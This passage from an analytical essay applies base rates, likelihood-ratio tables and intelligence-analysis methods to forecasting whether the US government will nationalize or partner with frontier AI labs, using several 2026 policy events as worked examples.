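A commenter on the post said the scores seemed wrong. The airplane scored 0, although Boeing, Lockheed and Grumman all worked for the government during the Second World War. Decoding the human genome also scored 0, although the government started, directed and largely funded the Human Genome Project. The author replied that most of the scores were Anderson-Samways's, and that the airplane's score referred to the Wright brothers, who had no government affiliation when they invented it. The author accepted that the scores were imperfect but thought them reasonable on average.

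Errors average out only if they go in both directions. If governments usually get involved after a technology is invented, scoring control at the moment of invention will consistently understate their role. The commenter argued similarly that AI already counts as outside government control by the standard applied to the Wright brothers, because academics invented neural networks decades ago with little government involvement. The author replied that a list mixing stages is defensible because nobody knows whether the crucial step toward AGI will be a scientific breakthrough, a huge increase in scale or a new combination of existing methods. The author added that, ideally, someone would score each stage separately and weight it by its importance for AGI.

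Changing both disputed scores from 0 to 1 would raise the base rate from 28% to 35% and remove the wartime effect. The Wright brothers' flight in 1903 and the completion of the genome in 2003 both count as peacetime by the post's definition, so the peacetime rate would rise from 19% to 36%, just above the wartime rate. Even with the original scores, chance alone would typically shift the gap between the wartime and peacetime rates by about 17 points in samples of this size, which is more than the gap itself. The cost adjustment is also fragile, because there are only eight costly cases and changing one score from 1 to 0 would lower their rate from 38% to 25%.

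The studies also classify the Manhattan Project differently. The post counts the people who worked on it as government employees, which is partly why it finds that outside contractors completed only 22% of government-controlled innovations. IAPS cites it as a model for a consortium, and finds that consortia and private contracts were the most common forms of government leadership. Both readings are defensible, but they lead to different expectations about whether private labs would survive a government project.

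### Whether AI belongs in these classes

Even perfect scores would be useful only if AI resembles the technologies on the list. The shares of the five IAPS classes run from 23% to 78%, so a forecaster's prior depends heavily on which resemblance they decide matters most. IAPS expected governments to lead megaprojects because they have more money than any single private actor. That is a good reason to expect governments to build a moon rocket, but AI companies are already paying for their own data centers. A shared feature should count for less when the reason it mattered no longer applies.

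The comparison with weapons is also weaker evidence for a takeover than it looks. *An AI Manhattan Project Is Not Inevitable* disputes Aschenbrenner's claim that AGI secrets will deserve the same protection as the plans for the B-21 bomber and the Columbia-class submarine. Much of the supply chain for both is private. Many of the "government-led" cases in the IAPS data were similar contracts, so a high government-led share among dual-use technologies is evidence for partnership at least as much as for nationalization.

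RAND, a policy research institute, compared AI with nuclear technology, the Internet, encryption and genetic engineering, and found that physical and non-physical assets pose different governance problems. Advanced AI depends on both. Officials can guard a data center much as they guard a reactor, but someone can send a file of model weights abroad over a network. Forecasters can therefore reasonably use nuclear history to estimate who might control the chips, but it is a poor guide to who might control the models.

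AI also differs from much of the list in its lack of state involvement, which *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) describes as a departure from historical technologies. If the government was going to lead AI as it led the atomic bomb, it would probably have started by now. The 23% for past AI developments partly reflects this, so it probably deserves more weight than the other classes.

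### Inventing a technology and taking over an industry

Both studies mostly measure who developed something new, which is their most serious weakness as a source for a nationalization prior. OpenAI, Anthropic and their rivals already exist, with staff, shareholders and customers. The government's share of past inventions includes both projects it started and projects it joined, and only the second kind resembles a takeover. A forecaster would do better to ask how often the government took over a technology that a private company was already developing.

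The 35 innovations in the IAPS data include no case of nationalization, meaning a project that began in one private lab and finished in a government one. One participant gave this as a reason for a low forecast. But the chance of nationalization could still be above zero. If one project in twelve were nationalized, a sample of 35 would contain no cases about one time in twenty. The evidence is even weaker if we exclude projects that the government started, since it could not take those over. If only 17 had begun privately, even a rate of one in six would produce no cases about one time in twenty.

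Reference classes may also be poorly suited to forecasting a takeover. *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013) favors historical comparison for most forecasts but notes that it can miss extreme outcomes that have no precedent. The IAPS definition excludes cases in which a government seizes a company after the company has finished the model. Cases such as the wartime seizure of the railroads in 1917 are a better guide to how governments treat working industries, although researchers at a seized AI lab, unlike railroads, could leave for a competitor.

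### From the workshop to a prior

Since the workshop, the time available for a government-led project has shrunk. METR, which evaluates AI models, estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, attribute a 1.7-fold speedup to AI, and expect AI that can replace the best human researchers to arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concludes from METR's report that Anthropic has already crossed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration. These figures measure overall progress, whereas AIR-10 covers only algorithmic research, so the 1.7 cannot be compared directly with the 10 in AIR-10. But if AIR-10 arrives in 2027, the government has very little time to organize the consortium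 that participants thought most likely. The chance of a government-led project should therefore be lower than it looked in 2025. More of the remaining risk of takeover comes after the companies have finished the system, and the workshop did not measure that risk.

To get a prior for nationalization, a forecaster has to decide how much of each workshop scenario would give the government either half the votes in a leading lab or the final say over its models. The 4% for takeover in mid-project counts in full. If half of the consortium and government-lab scenarios and a third of the compulsion scenario also qualify, the total is 14%. It could range from 4% if none of them qualify to 25% if they all do. The working definition's earlier deadline, January 1, 2030, lowers the figure, while late takeovers raise it, and neither study provides a way to measure these effects. A prior of 10% to 15% is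 reasonable, as long as the forecaster treats it as a judgment partly based on history.

The workshop helps much less with the other two end states, partnership and an arm's-length relation. The remaining 66% is the chance that no government-led project builds AIR-10 first, and it covers both. If the White House had the power to halt training runs, or if a law entitled it to copies of models, the relationship would be a partnership, but IAPS would still count the project as private. A forecaster has to use other evidence to divide the 66% between the two end states.

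The choice of prior affects every later estimate. A signpost with a likelihood ratio of 3 would move a forecaster who started at 4% to about 11%, and one who started at 25% to 50%. The two could agree on the likelihood ratio and still disagree about whether a takeover had become as likely as not.

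## Developments that fit several outcomes

Suppose Congress required every researcher at OpenAI to hold a security clearance. The rule would fit both nationalization and partnership. A government that ran the lab would want to vet its staff, but engineers who design stealth bombers at Northrop Grumman, a shareholder-owned company, hold clearances too. A forecaster might give the rule a 90% chance if nationalization is coming and an 80% chance if partnership is coming. The likelihood ratio is then only about 1.1, so the rule would hardly help anyone tell which is coming.

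Many events fit both nationalization and partnership because the two share most of their early steps. If a takeover comes only as a last resort, as The Cairo Review predicts, almost everything that precedes it would also precede a lasting partnership. Someone who checks only whether each event fits nationalization will grow more confident in that outcome each time, even though the same events also fit partnership.

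To avoid this, forecasters can draw up a table with the end states across the top and the signposts down the side. Each cell gives the probability that the event happens by a stated date if that end state follows. The strength of a signpost as evidence depends on how the probabilities in its row compare with one another, not on how high they are. An event with a 5% chance under nationalization and a 0.5% chance under each of the other two end states probably won't happen, but it would be strong evidence for nationalization if it did.

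### What Cold War analysts could not tell apart

American intelligence analysts tried a table of this kind during the Cold War. The National Indications Center was responsible for warning of an attack by the Soviet Union, China or their allies. Its analysts used a list of 123 actions that a hostile country might take in preparation, such as moving long-range bombers to forward bases or canceling its scientists' trips abroad. *A Study in Indications Methodology*, a formerly secret article by Ramsey and Boerner, examined whether these indicators could show which kind of hostile action was coming.

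They wrote down seven hypotheses: a premeditated surprise attack, a pre-emptive attack, the escalation of a limited war into a general one, a limited war, guerrilla warfare, a diplomatic crisis with no military intent, and the military suppression of an internal conflict. They then chose a sample of 28 indicators and asked five people familiar with warning work to rate each one against every hypothesis, which came to 196 ratings per person. A rating of +2 meant the indicator strongly supported the hypothesis, 0 meant it made no difference, and −2 meant it counted strongly against the hypothesis.

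The judges agreed closely on many indicators. Some of their differences came from temperament, since one judge might avoid the extreme ratings that another used freely. On other indicators they hardly agreed, so Ramsey and Boerner asked them to write down their reasons. Some of these disagreements were fundamental. Others arose because the judges had understood the hypotheses differently, and much of that disagreement disappeared when they clarified the terms and rated the indicators again. Ramsey and Boerner concluded that each hypothesis needed a far more precise definition, covering the attacker, the area attacked, the degree of surprise, the forces, the weapons, the targets and any diplomatic or economic measures.

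Forecasters who disagree about how much a federal stake in OpenAI tells them may likewise find that they mean different things by nationalization.

Ramsey and Boerner then kept all seven hypotheses but cut the indicators to eight to keep the calculations short. They averaged the judges' ratings and drew a profile for each hypothesis, a line showing how strongly each indicator counted for or against it. Limited war and guerrilla warfare had the most similar profiles. Those of the diplomatic crisis and the suppression of an internal conflict were also somewhat similar, and the other three hypotheses each had a distinct profile.

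When two hypotheses have nearly the same profile, an analyst could see all eight indicators appear and still not know which hypothesis was true. More evidence of the same kind would not help, so the analyst would need a new indicator that is likely under one hypothesis and unlikely under the other. Forecasters could face this problem with nationalization and partnership if they watch only for contracts, clearances and White House meetings.

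The study is better evidence about how experts think than about forecasting. Ramsey and Boerner never checked the ratings against real crises, so five judges who shared a mistaken picture of Soviet planning could have produced equally neat profiles. Ramsey and Boerner had also expected premeditated and pre-emptive attacks to resemble each other, but the judges rated them differently, perhaps because they were unsure how much deception to expect before a premeditated attack.

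They acknowledged other faults. The indicators had no dates or quantities, so each judge had to decide what counted as a "major" deployment. The judges also had to imagine the state of international relations for themselves, and they rated each indicator in isolation, although analysts usually see several at once. The ratings did not account for how likely an event was to occur or to be detected.

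### Choosing the rows

The CIA's *A Tradecraft Primer*, a handbook of structured methods for intelligence analysts, includes a simpler technique for tracking signposts. Analysts list the events they would expect under each scenario, review the lists regularly, and favor the scenario with the most events observed so far. Keeping separate lists makes analysts consider more than one future. But an event on two lists adds a point to both scenarios, and a scenario with a longer list has more chances to gain points. For the labs, the scores for nationalization and partnership could rise together for years, and the forecaster would learn only that an arm's-length relation was becoming less likely.

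Pherson Associates' training slides, *Indicators* (2012), offer stricter tests. A good indicator should be observable, valid, reliable, stable and unique. The contents of a classified briefing on AI labs fail the first test, since almost no forecaster will see them. A valid signpost measures what the forecaster cares about, whereas the size of a federal contract measures spending rather than control. If a signpost is reliable, two people looking at the same facts will agree on whether it has happened, which is unlikely for "tension between the White House and the labs". A stable signpost keeps the same meaning over the years. A rule that covers models above a fixed amount of computing power may apply to three companies when it is written and to hundreds a few years later.

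Uniqueness is the hardest test to pass because few single events point to only one outcome. Pherson Associates therefore defines an indicator as a set of events that would be very unlikely to occur together unless the thing in question were happening. Its slides list the signs of a drug laboratory, including covered windows, exhaust fans running in cold weather and acetone bought in bulk. A photographer might cover the windows and a restaurant might run the fans, but few innocent households would do all three. Similarly, security clearances for staff, federal approval of executives and a ban on private sales each have several possible explanations, but all three together would be hard to explain without a takeover.

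Pherson Associates use a matrix much like the one above to remove weak indicators. Analysts rate each indicator from "highly likely" to "highly unlikely" under every scenario, move the most diagnostic ones to the top, and drop those with few ratings of "unlikely" or "highly unlikely". An event that is likely under every scenario can't count against any of them, so there is little point in watching for it.

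Verbal probabilities are precise enough for deciding which rows to drop but not for updating a forecast, especially at the low end of the scale. "Highly unlikely" could mean 10% or 1%. If an event has a 60% chance under nationalization and is "highly unlikely" under another outcome, the likelihood ratio between the two is 6 at 10% and 60 at 1%. Forecasters should therefore estimate the smallest probabilities in a row most carefully.

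Neither Ramsey and Boerner nor Pherson Associates compared analysts' accuracy with and without such a table. The argument for the table is that Bayes' rule requires the numbers anyway, so a forecaster who doesn't write them down is still assuming some value for the chance of the event under partnership.

### Filling in the cells

Like the outcomes, each event needs a named lab or group of labs, a threshold and a deadline. A suitable event would be "By the end of 2027, the federal government owns shares in at least one of the four leading labs but holds less than half of the votes."

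The next step is to assume that one end state has come about and ask how often the event would have happened along the way. For example, a forecaster can picture a hundred histories in which the government has the final say over a lab's models by January 2030, and estimate how many included a minority stake by the end of 2027. Some would include one because officials bought shares first and then wanted more, while in others a crisis would have led straight to emergency control.

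One common mistake is to enter a low number because the end state itself seems unlikely. The prior already accounts for that, so this counts it twice. Another is to make the row add up to 100%. The priors must add up to 100%, but the numbers in a row can have almost any total because each is conditional on a different end state.

Finally, the forecaster compares neighboring columns. If the numbers for nationalization and partnership are close, the forecaster can look for an extra fact that would make them differ more, then split the row in two, one with that fact and one without.

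### A minority stake, step by step

The example below uses illustrative numbers. The priors are 10% for nationalization, 55% for partnership and 35% for an arm's-length relation. The event is that the government buys or accepts a minority stake in a lab by the end of 2027.

| End state | Prior | Chance of a stake under it | Product | Probability after a stake | Probability if there is none |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
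| Nationalization | 10% | 60% | 6.0% | 15% | 7% |
| Partnership | 55% | 50% | 27.5% | 71% | 45% |
| Arm's-length relation | 35% | 15% | 5.25% | 14% | 49% |

The products add up to 38.75%, which is the overall chance of a stake. (The last column repeats the calculation with the chances of no stake, which are 40%, 50% and 85%, and its figures add to 101 because of rounding.)

In the example, the purchase raises the forecast of nationalization by only about 5 points, although headline writers would probably call it a step toward nationalization. It lowers the forecast of an arm's-length relation by 21 points, and most of that probability moves to partnership. The stake is four times as likely under nationalization as under an arm's-length relation, but only 1.2 times as likely as under partnership.

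The result changes if the row is split into stakes that come with votes or a right to veto the company's decisions and stakes that don't. Suppose the 60% chance under nationalization splits into 45% for a stake with such rights and 15% for a passive one, the 50% under partnership into 15% and 35%, and the 15% under an arm's-length relation into 1% and 14%.

A stake with votes or a veto would then raise the probability of nationalization from 10% to 34%. A passive stake would lower it to 6%, because a government that planned to run a lab would be unlikely to accept dividends without control. A forecaster who knows only that the government has bought shares has to average over the two cases.

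The size of a stake is a poor guide to these rights. The Trump administration took about a tenth of Intel without a seat on the board. At US Steel it took a single "golden share", which lets the president block decisions such as moving production abroad.

### Four events of 2026

The table applies the same method to four well-known events, each followed by a version with an added detail that would make it more diagnostic. The probabilities are illustrative guesses that a forecaster could have made at the start of 2026, and every row starts from the priors of 10%, 55% and 35%. The events overlap, so multiplying the rows together would count some of the same evidence twice.

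| Signpost | Chance if nationalization | Chance if partnership | Chance if arm's-length | Forecast afterwards, in the same order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government acquires a minority stake in a lab | 60% | 50% | 15% | 15%, 71%, 14% |
| The stake carries votes or a veto | 45% | 15% | 1% | 34%, 63%, 3% |
| Order invites labs to give early access to models | 70% | 70% | 50% | 11%, 61%, 28% |
| Law compels labs to give early access | 60% | 50% | 4% | 17%, 79%, 4% |
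| Officials restrict one model for a few weeks | 50% | 45% | 25% | 13%, 64%, 23% |
| Every new model needs federal permission, with no end date | 50% | 30% | 2% | 23%, 74%, 3% |
| Agency asks labs to pause a line of research | 60% | 50% | 35% | 13%, 60%, 27% |
| Officials order the pause and direct the remaining work | 30% | 6% | 1% | 45%, 50%, 5% |

### Shares for the public

The idea of the government taking stakes in the labs came from OpenAI, although Trump's remark about it on June 5 sounded like a threat. According to Tech Times, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, first proposed it to the administration in early 2025. In April 2026 the company published a plan for a "Public Wealth Fund", to which it would donate shares. Anthropic was not in talks about giving up equity. On June 10, in remarks quoted by Techdirt, Trump said he would soon meet "12 or 15 executives" to discuss "giving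 back something to the public".

The offer became more specific in July. BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI may hand Trump a 5% stake* (2026), a Reuters story, cites a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI had discussed giving the government 5% of the company and had proposed that its American rivals do the same. Reuters could not immediately verify the report, and it was unclear whether the rivals would agree. The stake would be worth about $42.6 billion at the $852 billion valuation from OpenAI's March funding round.

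These facts fit a company trying to improve its standing with the government at least as well as they fit a government trying to take over a company. OpenAI and Anthropic were both planning to go public and had reason to want predictable treatment from regulators. Anthropic also refused, and a government set on ownership would not usually let a leading lab decline.

A remark or an offer is also weaker evidence than a purchase. Stan (2026), in *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%*, pointed out that no legal mechanism existed for giving the public a stake. Suppose the news from June and July raised the chance of a stake by the end of 2027 from 39% to 60%. If the news matters only because it makes a purchase more likely, the new forecast is a weighted average of the last two columns of the worked example. The probability of nationalization is then 0.6 times its probability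 after a stake plus 0.4 times its probability without one, or about 12%, a change of 2 points.

Under the working definitions, a government stake of any size would create a partnership if it came with a veto over the choice of chief executive or the release of new models. Forecasters should therefore read the terms of any agreement, especially the voting rights, before revising a forecast based on the size of the stake.

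### The June order on early access

Trump signed the order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* on June 2. In its opening section, he credits the industry's innovation for America's lead in AI and refuses to stifle it with "overly burdensome regulation". But the rest of the order brings intelligence officials close to the labs' unreleased work.

It directs agencies to develop a classified test of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks and other advanced cyber tasks. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), consulting other officials, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models", as the law firm Pillsbury explains. A developer may ask for this decision, give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it, and help choose those partners.

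The developer is also free to do none of this. Built In's *Trump’s AI Oversight Executive Order, Explained* quotes a clause under which the order creates no "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". According to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an earlier draft would have given the government up to 90 days, and some industry officials had pushed for 14. The final 30 days looks like the result of bargaining, as one would expect if the companies had some influence over their terms.

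A voluntary scheme is compatible with all three end states. A government would probably study a lab's models before taking the lab over, but it would also study them if it wanted a lasting partnership, and might do so just to protect its own networks. The order therefore leaves the probability of nationalization in the table almost unchanged, at 11%. The clause against licensing is weak evidence against nationalization, but the president could remove it with another order.

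Early access would be more diagnostic if the law required it, but mainly for distinguishing partnership from an arm's-length relation. A law requiring labs to hand over every covered model would cut the probability of an arm's-length relation from 35% to 4%, but raise the probability of nationalization only to 17%. To distinguish nationalization from partnership, a forecaster should look for a power to give orders as well as to inspect, such as the right to make a lab train a model it had decided against.

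Compulsion can also develop without a new law. Under the order, officials share their test results with developers only "as appropriate" and have no deadline for responding. WSGR Data Advisor (2026), a law firm's publication, adds that developers have little ability to challenge a model's classification. If customers or insurers came to expect a favorable result, a lab could find it costly to release a model while officials were still reviewing it.

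The White House was still relying on promises in the fall. On September 29, six AI companies signed an accord with Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary, but Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering whether to make it binding. Under the working definitions, a binding version would create a partnership only if officials had a continuing role, such as approving the audits before a model could be released.

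### The restriction on Fable 5

The government did use legal force over Fable 5, Anthropic's public version of its Mythos model. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes the action as an export-control directive from the Commerce Department. It required Anthropic to get a license before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person, including foreign nationals living in the United States. Anthropic could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it disabled the models for everyone. Businesses and government agencies in allied countries lost access without warning.

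Legally, the government had only restricted exports of a leading AI model. Americans lost service too because Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so most people saw the government shut the model down worldwide. Export controls are a familiar form of general regulation, and the government applies them to machine tools and computer chips without running the companies that make them. A forecaster who updated on the shutdown would have overestimated the power that officials had claimed.

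The restriction was also short. The government imposed it in June and removed it on June 30. In that time, the government gained no say over what Anthropic would train next and no permanent say over what it would release. In the table, a temporary restriction on one model raises the probability of nationalization from 10% to 13%.

BNN Bloomberg reports that OpenAI delayed the wide release of its GPT-5.6 model that month at the administration's request, days after Anthropic had suspended access to its models. OpenAI received a request and Anthropic an order, but customers of both had to wait. OpenAI may have agreed with the officials' concerns, or it may have concluded from Anthropic's case that refusing would bring an order of its own. Only the second explanation involves control, but outside observers couldn't tell from the delay which one was true.

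A restriction like this would help distinguish between the outcomes if it were permanent and broad. If the Commerce Department permanently required a license for every new model above some level of ability, both at home and abroad, labs would need permission for their main business. That would nearly rule out an arm's-length relationship and raise the probability of nationalization to 23%. The Cairo Review expects the confusion over Fable 5 to strengthen the case for a formal review process. Such a process would again favor partnership more than nationalization, unless officials could refuse permission for any reason.

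The Cairo Review also suggests that cloud companies may become informal regulators of AI, because labs depend on a few of them to train models and serve customers. Officials could then influence releases by pressuring those companies rather than the labs. A forecaster who watches only orders addressed to labs would miss this.

### The NSA's request about cryptography

In the second half of 2026, AI labs began to find weaknesses in the mathematics that protects much of the internet. VandeHei (2026) reported in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the government they were making much faster progress than expected. They had not broken the encryption in common use, but they believed they might be able to with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause the work. Intelligence officials feared, among other things,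 that China could steal the results.

The *New York Times* had described the request a few days earlier. According to its account, as summarized in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026), the NSA also wanted any further research kept within a small team that would coordinate closely with the agency. Neither the NSA nor the companies had confirmed or denied the request when Faisal wrote on December 4.

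The companies gave their own version the next day in a joint statement published by Anthropic (2026). They said their researchers had separately found weaknesses while testing unreleased models, had promptly told the government, and had consulted closely with it on "what to disclose and when". They also said they had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods. They did not mention a request to pause or announce a pause. They cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making the same discoveries.

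That last point is some evidence against government control, because a company under orders would probably not argue publicly against the policy it had to follow. But the statement was hardly a protest. The White House circulated it alongside one from Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes the statements as coordinated. Clayton reminded the companies of their promises in the September accord. Two companies that withhold dangerous findings and discuss disclosure with an intelligence agency are behaving as one would expect under partnership, but security researchers often do much the same without one. The table gives a request of this kind a likelihood ratio of only 1.2 between nationalization and partnership.

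VandeHei's article makes a more important claim for this forecast, that the NSA examines unreleased models more closely than the public knows and occasionally slows them, and that the administration "has rejected or pulled back several models". If these rejections bind the labs and continue from one model to the next, the United States already has what the working definitions call a partnership. The article does not name the models or cite a legal basis for rejecting them. A lab that withdrew a model because it found the NSA's evidence convincing would still have made the final decision itself. For now, a judge following the rule for unclear evidence would still choose an arm's-length relation, but with much less confidence than after the June order.

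Secrecy also makes a lack of news weaker evidence. Suppose the NSA has a binding veto over releases in 80% of the futures that lead to partnership and in 10% of those that lead to an arm's-length relation. If the veto were always public, its absence would be strong evidence against partnership, with a likelihood ratio of 20% to 90%, or about 0.22. If reporters uncover only a quarter of such arrangements, they will report nothing in 80% of the partnership futures and 97.5% of the arm's-length ones. The ratio is then about 0.82, so months without a story should change the forecast only slightly. Ramsey and Boerner's ratings left out this chance of detection.

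Whether a company could refuse the request for cryptography research, and who directs the small team, would be much stronger evidence than the request itself. If Anthropic chooses the researchers, sets their goals and keeps the NSA informed, the team is a security measure inside a private company. Officials control part of the lab if the NSA can choose the researchers, assign them problems and forbid Anthropic to use the results in its next model. That would still fall short of nationalization if it covered only cryptography. But governments rarely take direct charge of a private company's researchers under the other two end states, so the last row of the table gives such control a ratio of 5 between nationalization and partnership, the highest of the eight.

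## Leading and lagging signposts and which are worth watching

A signpost can distinguish the end states almost perfectly and still be useless because it appears too late. If the Treasury acquired most of OpenAI's voting shares, the outcome would be obvious, but six months earlier the only evidence might have been a paragraph in a draft bill, which proves very little. Forecasters therefore have to consider when a signpost would appear and how much they can expect to learn by watching for it.

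Economists have the same problem with recessions. The Conference Board (2026), a business research group, publishes three monthly indexes of the US economy. The leading index combines ten measures that tend to turn about seven months before the economy does, such as building permits, stock prices and new claims for unemployment insurance. The coincident index combines four measures of the current state of the economy, including payroll employment and industrial production. The lagging index turns after the economy does.

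A leading signpost of AI lab nationalization appears before the government takes over a lab, a coincident one appears during the takeover, and a lagging one appears afterwards.

### Causes, preparations and confirmations

Some leading signposts are causes of a takeover. A sudden jump in what models can do, or a Chinese breakthrough, might make officials want control of a lab. Others are preparations by officials already considering a takeover. They might ask lawyers whether it would be legal, put money for it in a budget request, or recruit people who could run a lab. Lagging signposts confirm a takeover after the government has acted. They appear when title to the company changes hands, Congress pays the running costs, and shareholders claim compensation.

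Causes show that officials are under pressure, but officials could respond to the same shock by seizing a lab, licensing it or doing nothing. Their preparations show which response they have in mind, though governments also plan for many things they never do.

| Signpost | Role | Timing | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A lab declares its new model too dangerous for general release | Cause | Leading | It has already happened without a takeover |
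| Officials learn of a major training run only after it ends | Cause | Leading | The public may never hear of it |
| A military command cannot do its work without one lab's model | Cause | Leading | Dependence grows slowly and mostly in secret |
| A Chinese lab overtakes the best American models | Cause | Leading | Officials might respond with subsidies or export controls |
| A draft bill tells an agency to study nationalization | Preparation | Leading | It costs the sponsor almost nothing |
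| Government lawyers write an opinion on how to take over a lab | Preparation | Leading | Such opinions are usually confidential |
| An agency requests money to run a lab | Preparation | Leading | Congress can ignore the request |
| An agency recruits managers for a lab it does not control | Preparation | Leading, perhaps by weeks | The jobs may belong to an ordinary research program |
| The president signs an order giving officials the final say over a lab's models | The takeover itself | Coincident | A court could block it |
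| The government receives title to most of a lab's voting shares | Confirmation | Lagging after a seizure, coincident in a purchase | The decision came earlier |
| Congress appropriates money for a seized lab's running costs | Confirmation | Lagging | It may take months |
| Shareholders claim compensation for a seized lab | Confirmation | Lagging | It may take months |

Whether an event comes before or after a takeover can depend on how the takeover happens. In Aschenbrenner's forecast, Congress appropriates trillions of dollars for a national project, so a large appropriation would come early. If a president seized a lab in an emergency, Congress would probably vote the money later. Forecasters should write down which route they are assuming when they choose the signpost.

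Lagging signposts are still useful for scoring forecasts, and they can reveal a takeover that officials kept secret. If the government took control of a lab under a classified order, a shareholder's lawsuit might be the first public evidence.

### The Cairo Review's four triggers

The four causes in the table are versions of triggers that The Cairo Review expects could bring Washington closer to control. The first is a model that crosses a widely recognized threshold in cyber operations, biology, autonomous research or strategic planning, especially if the lab admits that releasing it would be unsafe. The second is a loss of visibility, in which regulators learn about a training run or capability jump too late, or cannot evaluate it independently. The third is that the government comes to depend on models for cyber operations, targeting or logistics, and demands the right to override the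 company. The fourth is a geopolitical shock, such as a Chinese breakthrough or evidence that a rival has paired advanced models with its military.

These triggers are weaker evidence for nationalization than they may sound. The Cairo Review expects them to push the government toward a stage with classified development, secure facilities and priority access to chips and power, "or beyond" it. A lab in that stage could remain private, so the triggers might raise the probability of partnership more than that of nationalization.

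The capability trigger has also arguably occurred already. The Cairo Review calls Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos an early version of it, and in December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI said they were withholding cryptographic findings they considered dangerous. Neither event led to a takeover. Under the original wording, a forecaster would have to count the trigger again with each dangerous model, even though each repetition without a takeover makes it less informative. Forecasters would do better to set a higher threshold in advance, such as a cyberattack by an AI model that shuts down a regional power grid for a day.

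The other triggers need similar work. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Issue Decomposition* (2022) describes a method for dividing a broad question into drivers, the forces that influence the answer, and then finding signals, the specific events or measurements that show where each driver is heading. Loss of visibility is a driver, and one possible signal is a senior official testifying to Congress by the end of 2027 that the government learned of a leading lab's training run only after it had finished. The testimony might come months after the run, so it would give less warning than the trigger itself, but outsiders could see it.

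Events that forecasters expect to lead to nationalization can also make it less likely. An AI disaster could persuade Congress to create a strong licensing agency, which might make a takeover seem unnecessary. A forecaster should therefore estimate the chance of each response before deciding that a shock favors nationalization.

### Senator Blackburn's draft

In March 2026, Senator Marsha Blackburn released a discussion draft of the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act, which runs to nearly 300 pages and covers subjects from children's safety to data center permits. One provision directs the Department of Energy to study nationalization (Foundation for American Innovation, *The TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Is a Disaster*, 2026). The Cairo Review quotes the draft's phrase "potential nationalization or other strategic measures" and interprets it as an early sign of contingency planning, not an immediate policy plan.

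The words about nationalization in Blackburn's draft also appear in an earlier bill, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, which suggests that Blackburn's staff borrowed them. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced that bill in September 2025. It would have the Department of Energy test advanced AI systems and propose options for government oversight, including nationalization, if superintelligence seemed likely to arise. In October 2025, Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* called the nationalization clause perhaps the bill's most controversial.

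Counting the two bills as separate evidence would therefore be a mistake. Even the first was weak evidence, since it proposed a study rather than a takeover. Hundreds of members of Congress can introduce bills, so at least one bill was likely to mention nationalization whether or not nationalization was coming. Suppose a forecaster had put the chance of such a clause by the end of 2026 at 95% if nationalization was coming and 85% if it wasn't. The likelihood ratio would be about 1.1, which would move a forecast from 10% to 11%.

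Blackburn's draft is also a long way from becoming law. The law firm Alston & Bird notes that it may never enter formal proceedings, and expects long negotiations and possible restructuring if it does. A committee vote for the clause would be a better signpost than the draft, because several senators would have to support it in public. An Energy Department plan that named a lab, a legal power and a budget would be much better still.

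### Earlier warnings are less reliable

An early signpost gives more warning than a late one but predicts a takeover less reliably, because more steps still have to follow. Suppose a takeover requires a capability shock, then a legal opinion, then a signed order, and finally officials in charge at the lab. If each step leads to the next half the time and there is no other route, the chance of a takeover is 12.5% after the shock, 25% after the legal opinion and 50% after the order. The shock might come a year before the takeover and the order only a week before.

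With these numbers, a 10% prior implies that the shock was already 80% likely, so someone who started at 10% would learn little from seeing it. By the time the forecast reaches 50%, there may be no time to act.

The Leading Economic Index shows that early warnings can fail even when they have far more data behind them than signposts for nationalization do. It currently signals a recession when the index falls at an annual rate of more than 4.3% over six months and about half or more of its components weaken. The second condition prevents a collapse in one measure from triggering the signal alone.

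The Leading Economic Index signaled a recession from the summer of 2022 until February 2024. When the signal ended, the index had just fallen for the 23rd month in a row, according to CUInsight's *Leading Economic Index no longer signals U.S. recession*. The index usually leads recessions by about seven months, so one should have begun in early 2023, but none did. The Conference Board (2024) withdrew the signal because six of the ten components had made positive contributions to the index over the previous six months. It also dropped its forecast of a recession in 2024.

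The signal returned in 2025. The Conference Board first said it last appeared in August, but its March 2026 release gave September. The index's six-month growth rate turned positive only in July 2026, for the first time in more than four years, and dpa-AFX's *U.S. Leading Economic Index Unexpectedly Unchanged In September* (2026) reported no change in September. The economy kept growing, and Econbrowser's *Business Cycle Indicators for October* (2026) gives an annual growth rate of 4.2% for the third quarter of 2026. Employment has been weaker than output, and consumption was flat over the latest two months, so a slowdown may still come. But a forecaster who acted on the 2022 signal would have spent four years preparing for a recession that had not arrived.

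Changes in the economy may be part of the explanation. Four of the ten components measure factory hours or orders, whereas the Conference Board expects investment in AI to drive growth. Signposts for nationalization could also go out of date. A list based on past takeovers of railroads or weapons plants might omit ways a government could control a software company, such as by pressuring the cloud provider that hosts its models.

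The economists could test their index against past recessions, but there have been no government takeovers of American AI labs to test signposts against. It is therefore reasonable to give early signposts modest ratios until a broader history of takeover threats provides better numbers.

### When there is no lead time

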